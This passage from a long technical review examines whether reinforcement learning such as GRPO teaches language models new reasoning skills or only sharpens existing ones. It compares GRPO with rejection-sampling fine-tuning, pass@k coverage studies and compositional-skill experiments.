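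Three rounds of RFT recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point advantage. The other 7.7 points reflect all the remaining differences between the methods, including GRPO's use of failed samples, its comparison of samples within each group, its higher learning rate and its 300 refreshes of the samples, compared with three for iterated RFT. RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's advantage.

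About three quarters of GRPO's improvement over the base model on the curated set came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of them and GRPO solved 52.7%, while the RFT models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. GRPO trained only on easy problems still solved 40.7% of the hard ones, so training on easier prompts did raise p on harder ones. The base model could already solve these problems some of the time, and GRPO made rare successes common without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. On the first 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% at least once in 64 attempts, and no trained model did better.

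GRPO's responses were also longer, and more of them hit the limit of 4,352 tokens and scored zero. Chaudhry's version did not divide the advantage by response length, so the bias that Samineni and colleagues describe is probably not the only cause of the longer responses. Even if every cut-off RFT response is counted as correct and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong, GRPO is still 7.8 points ahead on the curated set. Chaudhry drew no conclusion from a separate set of longer problems because so many responses were cut off.

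The evidence comes from one author, Chaudhry, who used one synthetic task and one base model and trained only a small set of added parameters. The smaller effects are uncertain because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change test accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Iterated RFT gained 3.2 points, which is not much more, and it also took more training steps than the single round.

RFT might also have done better with a different selection rule. Chaudhry set no limit on the number of responses kept per prompt, so easy problems dominated the training data. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses (7.5%). Since GRPO's advantage was largest on hard problems, capping the responses kept per prompt or sampling more responses to hard problems could have narrowed the gap.

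### Why these results can all hold

Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap between successes-only training and GRPO, but Chaudhry found a large one. The main difference is probably how each study collected its successes. In 100 iterations, RAFT would work through about 100,000 different problems, sampling responses to each from a recent version of the model. That is close to the conditions of the gradient identity, under which failures add nothing on average. Chaudhry's RFT took four passes over the base model's responses to 73 problems.

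If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, RFT gets about ten correct responses from its 192 samples and trains on them repeatedly. GRPO samples a new group of eight responses each time it returns to a curated problem, which happens about 33 times. The first group has only about a one-in-three chance of containing a success, but if training raises the solve rate to 50%, a later group contains four on average, all sampled from the current model. Both methods use the same verifier, but RFT applies it only to the first batch, while GRPO keeps applying it to new responses.

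The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this account. With fresh samples, training only on successes came within 2.2 points of GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on MATH, but with less variety. Fresh samples therefore seem to explain most of the difference in single-attempt accuracy, while failures seem mainly to protect variety, which can also improve accuracy later in a long run. Resampling at every step in Chaudhry's setting, while training only on successes and limiting the number kept per prompt, could test this, but Chaudhry did not have the computing budget.

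### When checking is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why RL helps. They start by comparing two ways to train a policy on a fixed set of human preference comparisons. A developer can train the policy directly with DPO, or train a reward model on the comparisons and then use it to score the policy's new responses. The second method cannot add information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on those comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, with policies and reward models that can represent the same preferences.

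In practice the second route worked better. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both routes. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and DPO trained on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The online models won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO on the same data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier.

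Their explanation is that judging a response can be simpler than writing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires choosing the right direction at every junction. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn. Once the reward model has learned it, RL only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while direct training has to search among all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and larger reward models brought no visible benefit.

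This argument doesn't explain the gap between GRPO and RFT in Chaudhry's experiment. Both methods shared an exact verifier, so neither had to learn how to judge a response. Judging wasn't intrinsically easy either, because without the stored answer a checker would have to do the same calculation as the model. The argument better explains why a developer should score new responses instead of imitating a fixed dataset. One round of RFT falls between the two, since the verifier selects the dataset and the model then imitates it. Unlike the reward model in the summarisation experiment, a verifier with access to the true answers can add information that wasn't in the training data each time it checks a new response.

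Easy checking is not sufficient either. In Countdown, a program can check a proposed expression instantly, but finding a correct one may require a long search. Samineni and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on this task with three methods: GRPO, training on successes only, and training with equal weights on successes and failures. The model scored 0.00% before training and after each method. The three-billion-parameter version started at almost zero and reached between 54.9% and 56.9% with the same methods.

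## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems the base model cannot

Chaudhry's GRPO models were much more reliable than their base model, but none of them solved more test problems within 64 attempts. Other researchers have made the same comparison with larger models and thousands of attempts per problem. They disagree about whether RL only makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve or also lets them solve new ones.

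### Comparing models over many attempts

The usual test compares pass@k for the base model and the RL-trained model as k grows. If RL only raises the probability of solutions the base model can already produce, the base model should catch up at large k. If RL has made new problems solvable, the trained model should keep some of its lead.

The base model can also overtake the trained model when both get more attempts. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

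Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a solution. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the correct one within 1,024 attempts. Guessing helps a model more when its answers vary more, which usually favours the base model. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem from Qwen2.5-32B and from a version trained with RL. The spread was equivalent to about eleven equally common answers per problem before RL and about three afterwards.

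A finite number of attempts also can't show that a model never solves a problem. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures, the probability of success on each attempt could still be as high as one in 2,700 (at 95% confidence). And on some benchmarks, RL has no room to increase coverage. A seven-billion-parameter base model in their study solved every AIME 2025 problem at least once in 8,192 attempts.

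### Base models that caught up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The RL-trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

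They also followed a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH.

| GRPO steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

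On the test problems, the first 150 steps produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered coverage by 4.4 points. But coverage doesn't always fall. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same test problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the algorithms finished slightly above the base model.

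The RL models solved few problems that their base models had missed. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Guessing probably does not explain the coding results, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

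Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes in mathematics. They first removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. Among the remaining problems with success rates below 5%, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge, and the RL model for four of six. On GSM8K the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of the base model's rare successes, although the AIME sample is very small.

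Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model can already produce every reasoning path that the RL model uses. They have less evidence for this stronger claim. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the tokens of a text higher probability on average, on responses to two AIME problems. The RL model's responses had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own more typical responses. But an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely steps. In a 1,000-token response, ten tokens with a probability of one in a thousand raise the perplexity by only 7% compared with ten certain tokens, but make the response 10^30 times less likely.

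### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that guessing distorts the comparison more than this. They count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Reading thousands of solutions by hand would take too long, so they used an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgements.

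They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. By this stricter measure, the RL model led at every k they tested, up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had scored the same RL model on AIME 2024 by final answers alone, and the base model overtook it as k increased.

The result suggests that, for some problems, the RL model found a valid solution within 1,024 attempts while the base model reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. However, this conclusion depends on the judge, which would favour the RL model if it rejected brief but sound solutions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the RL model's responses averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 1,400 for the base model.

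Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of the model's responses reason correctly, and the answer is right in 90% of responses with correct reasoning and 10% of those with faulty reasoning. The average reward is 0.26. With a large group of samples, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36, so correct reasoning becomes more common even though the verifier checks only the answer.

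This argument requires only that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. It concerns averages, so a faulty shortcut that reliably produces the right answer still gets a positive advantage. It also assumes that the sampled group contains some correct reasoning, so it doesn't explain how a model could find reasoning it almost never samples.

### Longer training and the questions it loses

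Another reply is that most RL runs stop too early. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, who published a recipe for prolonged RL called ProRL in 2025, suspected that earlier runs had covered too narrow a range of tasks and ended before real exploration began. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It uses GRPO with changes meant to preserve variety, including a KL penalty whose reference policy is periodically reset.

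*The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four authors with ProRL, tests ProRL and other RL models question by question. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics question and up to 2,048 per question on other benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter models, they used half those limits. They counted a question as solved if at least one response passed. The percentages below show the questions lost as a share of those the base model solved, and the questions gained as a share of those it missed.

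| RL model | Base model solved | Lost after RL | Base model missed | Gained after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) | 841 | 48 (5.7%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) | 633 | 28 (4.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,771 | 86 (3.1%) | 633 | 26 (4.1%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) | 509 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) | 453 | 16 (3.5%) |

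Every model lost more questions than it gained. If coverage had not changed, random variation between samples would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48, a difference far too large to be chance, but Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be. The base models had already solved most of the questions, so more could be lost than gained. The Phi-4 and AceReason models gained a larger share of the questions their base models had missed than they lost of the questions their base models had solved.

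These counts leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles that ProRL had trained on. Wu and colleagues tested it separately and found both gains and losses.

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Most attempts tested | Base, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
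| Arc_1d (patterns in rows of digits) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

In the graph-colouring puzzle, the model has to colour 20 points so that no two linked points share a colour. Wu and colleagues classify this puzzle as an expansion because ProRL stays ahead of the base model at every number of attempts they tested. But the base model's coverage was still rising quickly, from 41% of puzzles at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096, so it might well have caught up with more attempts.

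Boxnet is a stronger example. When the number of attempts rose from 4,096 to 16,384, the base model improved only from 30.8% to 34.5%, while ProRL went from 44.3% to 49.2%. Boxnet answers must follow a strict data format, so some of the gap may come from formatting. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and repaired common errors before scoring, but they still list better formatting as a possible cause. Their other hypothesis is that the base model can perform the individual operations and RL makes it better at combining them.

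Coverage fell with longer training in their experiment with DAPO on the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model. On 675 olympiad problems, with 256 attempts each, the model trained for 30 steps solved 13 problems that the base model did not and failed 22 that the base model solved. After 300 steps, those counts were 5 and 61, and pass@256 had fallen from the base model's 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, coverage rose at some intermediate checkpoints but ended below where it started.

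### How coverage can fall while reward rises

Suppose a prompt has one best answer with a reward of 1, a good answer with a reward of 0.9, and a thousand wrong answers with a reward of 0. The model has a separate adjustable score for each answer. On average, a policy-gradient update changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

The model starts with a probability of 16.7% for the best answer and 33.3% for the good one. The average reward is 0.467, so the first update raises the best answer's score by 0.089 and the good answer's by 0.144, in units of the learning rate. The good answer gains more because the model gives it twice as often. Each wrong answer is so rare that its score barely changes. Following these updates with exact gradients gives:

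| Stage of training | Best answer | Good answer | All wrong answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Early | 8.1% | 83.5% | 8.4% | 0.83 |
| Later | 1.6% | 97.4% | 1.0% | 0.89 |
| Lowest point for the best answer | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.90 |

The average reward rises throughout, while the best answer becomes about 40 times less likely. Its probability eventually recovers, but slowly, because the model rarely produces the best answer, which earns only 0.1 more than the good answer it usually gives. If the good answer earned 0.95 instead of 0.9, the best answer's probability would fall to about one in 180 million before recovering.

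Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove a general version for REINFORCE. They construct a prompt for which the base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Before the policy settles within ε of the highest possible reward, the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response rises to a peak that grows exponentially with 1/√ε. The number of training steps grows at least in proportion to that peak. The proof uses exact gradients, so drawing more samples per step would not solve the problem.

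With a single prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, this cannot happen under exact gradients, because the average reward is the success probability. Across many prompts, however, the average reward can rise while the success probability falls on some of them. In the earlier example with three kinds of prompt, suppose training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 on the easiest 90% of prompts and from 0.01 to 0.3 on the next 9%, but lowers it from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 on the hardest 1%. Average accuracy rises from 45% to 84%, but the average of 1/p also rises, from 110.8 to about 1,001. The hardest prompts produce almost no successes during training, so the reward does little to counteract the decline.

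Huang and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. The policy can come within ε of the highest reward only if the penalty's weight is no more than about ε, and such a weak penalty lets the policy drift from the base model. In the example, a policy that gives only the good answer has a divergence of 1.1 nats from the base model, compared with 1.8 nats for one that gives only the best answer. The divergence is an average over responses the new policy produces, so dropping a rare response adds little to it. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

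As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose a stronger penalty and regular resets of the reference policy to the current model. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the optimal policy for one stage multiplies each answer's probability by e^(2 × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This raises the best answer's probability from 17% to 33%. If the reference stayed fixed, the policy would stay there. Each reset allows another multiplication, and the best answer always gets the largest multiplier, so its probability reaches 79% after ten stages and 96% after twenty.

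The theory shows that the number of samples needed by variants of PPO (an older RL method that also clips its updates) and GRPO with such resets depends on the base model's coverage. The proof applies to models in which only a final layer is trained, on fixed features. Even in this setting, resets only preserve the coverage the base model already has.

Developers had already adopted resets to keep long runs stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose scores on programming-contest problems suddenly dropped. The team reset the reference policy and the optimizer's stored state, which let training continue effectively. ProRL also used resets and still lost 175 questions, so resets are at best a partial remedy.

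### Which choices RL changes

If RL only sharpens the base model, sharpening it without training might produce the same improvement. Power sampling does this by raising the probability of each whole response to a fixed power and rescaling the results. With a power of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The sampler approximates this distribution by repeatedly rewriting part of a response and accepting or rejecting the change according to the probabilities of the two versions.

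Karan and Du (2025) reported that power sampling, which requires no training, came close to GRPO on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems as well. It also tested token replacement, in which the base model writes the response, except that the RL model's most likely next token is used wherever it differs from the base model's. The table gives single-attempt accuracy.

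| Benchmark | Starting model | Base model | Power sampling | Token replacement | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 26.7% |
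| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 25.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling improved MATH-500 results by a few points but did not help consistently on AIME. Its one clear gain on AIME, for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, only matched greedy decoding. The sampler may partly explain the weak AIME results, since it nearly doubled the share of responses without a final answer, from 12.2% to 22.4%, under the 8,192-token limit used for all methods.

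The AIME results count against the idea that RL just amplifies responses that are already likely under the base model. Power sampling favours those responses, whether right or wrong, while RL favours responses that pass the verifier. The results don't rule out sharpening in the broader sense, because RL could still be choosing among responses the base model can already produce, using information about correctness that power sampling lacks.

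Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the RL model's recovered most of the accuracy gain. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using the RL model's token at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 in an average response, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL model scored 19.3%, so the replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval from 77% to 109%).

Part of the improvement comes from the first word. The RL model usually begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Replacing later tokens with the RL model's choices where the two models disagreed added another 5.2 points. When the base model started with "Alright" but used its own top token at those points, it reached only 14.7%, so the RL model's specific token choices mattered.

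Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit with simple rules. Inserting "Wait" at preset types of positions, to imitate the RL model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and it is unclear how many of them affected the solution.

Token replacement also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Only the advantage over the RL model was statistically significant. The RL model had apparently learned useful choices, but its responses were too similar to one another to benefit fully from them. Token replacement needs more computation per attempt because it runs both models at every token. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it reaches solutions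 the base model could never produce.

### The strongest case for each view

The best evidence for the sharpening view comes from experiments in which another training method expanded coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with supervised fine-tuning and with RL. Supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 on Minerva from 63.2% to 66.9%, while RL with DAPO lowered it to 55.2%, although DAPO was better on a single attempt. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above its base model at every k they tested. Both results show that pass@k can detect expansion when it occurs. The sharpening view predicts this difference between the methods, because the supervised models learned from solutions supplied from outside, whereas the RL model learned from solutions it generated itself.

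The expansion view is strongest when a model has a realistic number of attempts. On the 20-vertex graph-colouring puzzles, the base model needed on the order of 2,000 attempts per success, while ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 88% of the time. A gap this large can make a longer task practical even though the base model could already solve each part. If a task consisted of two such puzzles in a row, with only the final result checked, the base model would succeed about once in four million attempts and ProRL about 77% of the time.

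All of these comparisons use fairly small models. The largest had 32 billion parameters, while the token-replacement experiments go up to eight billion and Wu and colleagues' question counts go up to 14 billion. In those counts, the share of solved questions lost after RL fell from 6.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model to 2–3% at seven billion parameters and about 1% at 14 billion. The models also differed in their training recipes and in the number of attempts, so model size may not explain the decline.

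## How training has produced strategies the base model almost never used

Competition benchmarks are weak evidence about new strategies, because outsiders rarely know which methods were in a model's pretraining data. Several teams have therefore built artificial tasks where they control what the model has learned before RL begins. On some of these tasks, training raised success rates from near zero to levels the base model did not reach in hundreds of attempts.

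A right-or-wrong reward cannot start this process alone, because a batch without a success contains nothing to reinforce. In these experiments, the first successes became common enough to sample because the model practiced short combinations of known skills, received credit for partly correct answers, trained on easier problems that used the same method, or was given solutions from outside.

### Combining skills the model already has

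Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who named RFT, compared RL with iterated RFT on the same problems in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. The team showed the model each function's code and collected its correct predictions of the output. They then fine-tuned it on those predictions with the code deleted from the prompts, so it had to learn what each name meant.

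The second stage used nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), with a binary reward for the final output. The team divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other.

| Second stage of training | Test accuracy, two functions | Test accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
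| Iterated RFT on two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%. A model with an independent 80% chance of applying each function correctly would score 64% on two functions, 51% on three and 41% on four. The trained model scored well below that on longer chains, perhaps partly because later functions often receive longer strings.

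On five-function problems, the lead of a model trained with RL on one- and two-function problems over the starting model grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, the lead shrank as attempts increased, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that RL is unlikely to teach much that is new when it trains on benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve, and that testing on those benchmarks makes any new skills hard to detect.

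RL could get started here because two-function problems were hard, but the model could sometimes solve them. If a model solves such a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 responses, the size used in this experiment, has a 56% chance of including at least one correct response. Learning to handle two functions then made the model more likely to solve longer chains, although it never practised them.

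The model's mistakes also changed. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify responses to three-function problems. Before the second stage, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of them, and it still did so after iterated RFT. After RL on two-function problems, it no longer made this mistake, and its most common failure was misapplying a single function.

The skill carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. It solved 35% after RL on one- and two-function string problems, with no RL on Countdown. A model with the same string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

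### Why RFT did worse on the same problems

The string experiment is the most direct evidence that RL can teach a combination that iterated RFT misses, but it does not isolate the cause. As in Chaudhry's experiment, RL also had much fresher samples, because it drew new ones for every update of 16 problems. The experiment did not test training on successes alone with equally fresh samples, a method that nearly matched GRPO in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

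*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* concludes that RFT and RL differ in how selective they are, rather than in how much they explore. In the task it studies, the model works through small reduction steps, and a good strategy merges several steps into one. RFT explored plenty of merged steps, but many were shortcuts and much of its output was invalid. RL concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse.

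The number of training rounds could affect which strategy a model learns. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 80% of its responses and a sound method in 20%. The shortcut gives the right answer 30% of the time and the sound method 90%. The shortcut then produces 57% of the correct responses, so a model that copies them still uses it most of the time. If each round exactly reproduces the mix of strategies among the correct responses, the sound method accounts for 87% of responses after three rounds. RL makes hundreds of small selections, so it has more chances to reduce use of the shortcut. If this explanation is right, iterated RFT with many short rounds might learn the same strategy as RL.

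### New arrangements of familiar operations

Applying one more function is a limited kind of novelty, since the model repeats a pattern it already knows. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguish this from combining known operations in a new way. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the trained models solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles.

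To test whether the model could learn new arrangements, the team removed from training every three-number puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, and all four-number extensions of that form. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After RL on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the removed forms correctly. It learned the three-number form before the longer ones, which suggests that it was reusing smaller parts.

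Some arrangements stayed difficult, such as 8/(3 − 8/3), which makes 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3. A model that writes from left to right has to commit to "8 divided by" before it has worked out the divisor, 3 − 8/3. The table shows how often the smallest model's answers to four-number puzzles were correct when the last operation was a division.

| How the division splits the four numbers | Correct answers |
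|---|---|
| Two numbers divided by two | 88% |
| Three numbers divided by one | 77% |
| One number divided by three | 61% |

A similar preference appears in formal proofs. Park and colleagues studied steps where a 32-billion-parameter theorem prover split a proof into two parts. Proofs with the harder part second made up 35% of its supervised training data but 29% of its output after RL on the same problems. They did not have the model from just before RL, so they used the training data as a stand-in. The shift fits the idea that RL reinforces whichever structures succeed early and leaves some harder ones rare.

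Park and colleagues say their results are compatible with both sharpening and discovery. The base model could write the missing expressions, so it may have learned from RL when to use them. The team also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, under which the model learned the arrangements in a different order, but this comparison does not show what the model would have learned from its own samples under iterated RFT.

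### Which skills have to come first

RL can combine skills only if the model has them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested this with invented biographies in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025). Their questions required a model to combine facts memorized in training with facts given in the prompt. For example, the model might have to find a company's new editor in the prompt, then recall who that editor's business partner is and what the partner does.

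Supervised training on the combined questions produced 90.3% accuracy on familiar sequences of relations, but only 18.4% on questions with a relation that never appeared in the training questions. Training the two skills separately gave 35.2% and 24.1% on the same two kinds of question. RL on combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills separately. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well after the same RL.

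Starting accuracy does not explain the difference. The team also trained models on a small share of the combined questions until their accuracy was about the same as the starting accuracy of the model with both skills. These models gained almost nothing from RL. A model's success probability determines how soon it samples a correct response during RL, but not what it can learn from that response. It may learn less from a response that follows a memorized path than from one that retrieves each fact in turn.

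With 512 attempts per question, the RL model with both skills still outperformed its starting model. When the starting model had instead been trained directly on combined questions, it caught up with its RL version within 32 attempts. The experiment is strong evidence that the result of RL depends on earlier training, but weaker evidence about near-zero success rates, because the model with both skills already answered about a quarter to a third of the questions before RL.

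Cheng and colleagues also gave the model with both skills more supervised training on the same combined questions. The resulting model scored highest on familiar sequences, but the RL-trained model was more than twice as accurate on unseen relations. This comparison does not test iterated RFT, because the supervised examples were ready-made solutions and in iterated RFT the model would have written its own.

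*Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can fail to teach a model to chain calculations together even when the model has learned each one. Its problems use calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five parts substantially improved a model whose supervised training data had included some two-part chains. The same RL did not improve at all a model that had learned the individual calculations but had not been trained on any chains beforehand.

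*Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with the string experiment by Yuan and colleagues. The practice problems may have differed in difficulty, because Yuan and colleagues began RL with two functions, where successes were fairly common, whereas *Select and Improve* began with at least three parts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had probably also seen nested functions in ordinary code during pretraining.

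Developers' choice of practice problems therefore matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but training on the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks. It recommends prioritizing multi-step problems that a program can check.

### Partial credit for programs

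When a model can't solve even the simplest useful problem, a reward that ranks its failed attempts can still provide a training signal. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* using Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small new programming language, which no model could have seen in pretraining. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and route the robot depending on what is on the tape.

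In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. That result is consistent with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,300, but ordinary GRPO made no progress. The team then tried rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed.

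| Reward during RL | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong throughout | none, no progress |
| Share of tests passed throughout | below 0.01%, with the reward levelling off after about 100 steps |
| Share of tests passed, then right or wrong | below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then nearly 100% |

Partial credit can reward the wrong kind of program. If half the test tapes belong to robots that the factory should accept, a factory that accepts every robot scores 0.5 without checking any tape. Switching back to a right-or-wrong reward for the whole program removes that partial credit.

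The warm-up only had to raise the rate of complete solutions from negligible to rare. Each training step used 768 responses, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. Over 450 steps, a success rate of 0.01% would produce about 35 successes, while a rate of one in a million would produce an average of 0.35. Because every puzzle in the family calls for a similar construction, a success on one can improve the model's chances on the others. That may help explain why accuracy rose so steeply once the model began to learn. Sun and colleagues call the late jump "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period of apparent stagnation.

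This result is stronger evidence of a new capability than most results on competition benchmarks. Before training, the model solved no puzzles in 128 attempts. Afterward it could solve the whole family, though no teacher had shown it a solution. The extra information came from the test cases, which made it possible to distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones.

Iterated RFT could use the same information. A developer could keep the program that passes the most tests in each group, even if none passes all of them, and later keep only complete solutions. The main experiments do not include this comparison. In the closest test, the team stored successful responses and added up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle. The jump came earlier, but progress after it was slower than with fresh samples alone, so old successes seem to be most useful while new ones are scarce.

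Partial credit was not enough on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution during training. This share is a cruder signal than the step-by-step checks in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theory, because a program can pass most tests with a design that cannot be extended to pass the rest.

### Easier problems that share a method

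Training on easier problems can also raise a near-zero success rate if those problems teach something the hard problem needs. Sun and colleagues tested two training sequences for the same family of Manufactoria puzzles. Both began with basic puzzles and then added an intermediate family of similar difficulty. When the intermediate puzzles required recognizing patterns of colours, the model went on to solve nearly all the target puzzles. When they required treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, its success rate on the target puzzles stayed low.

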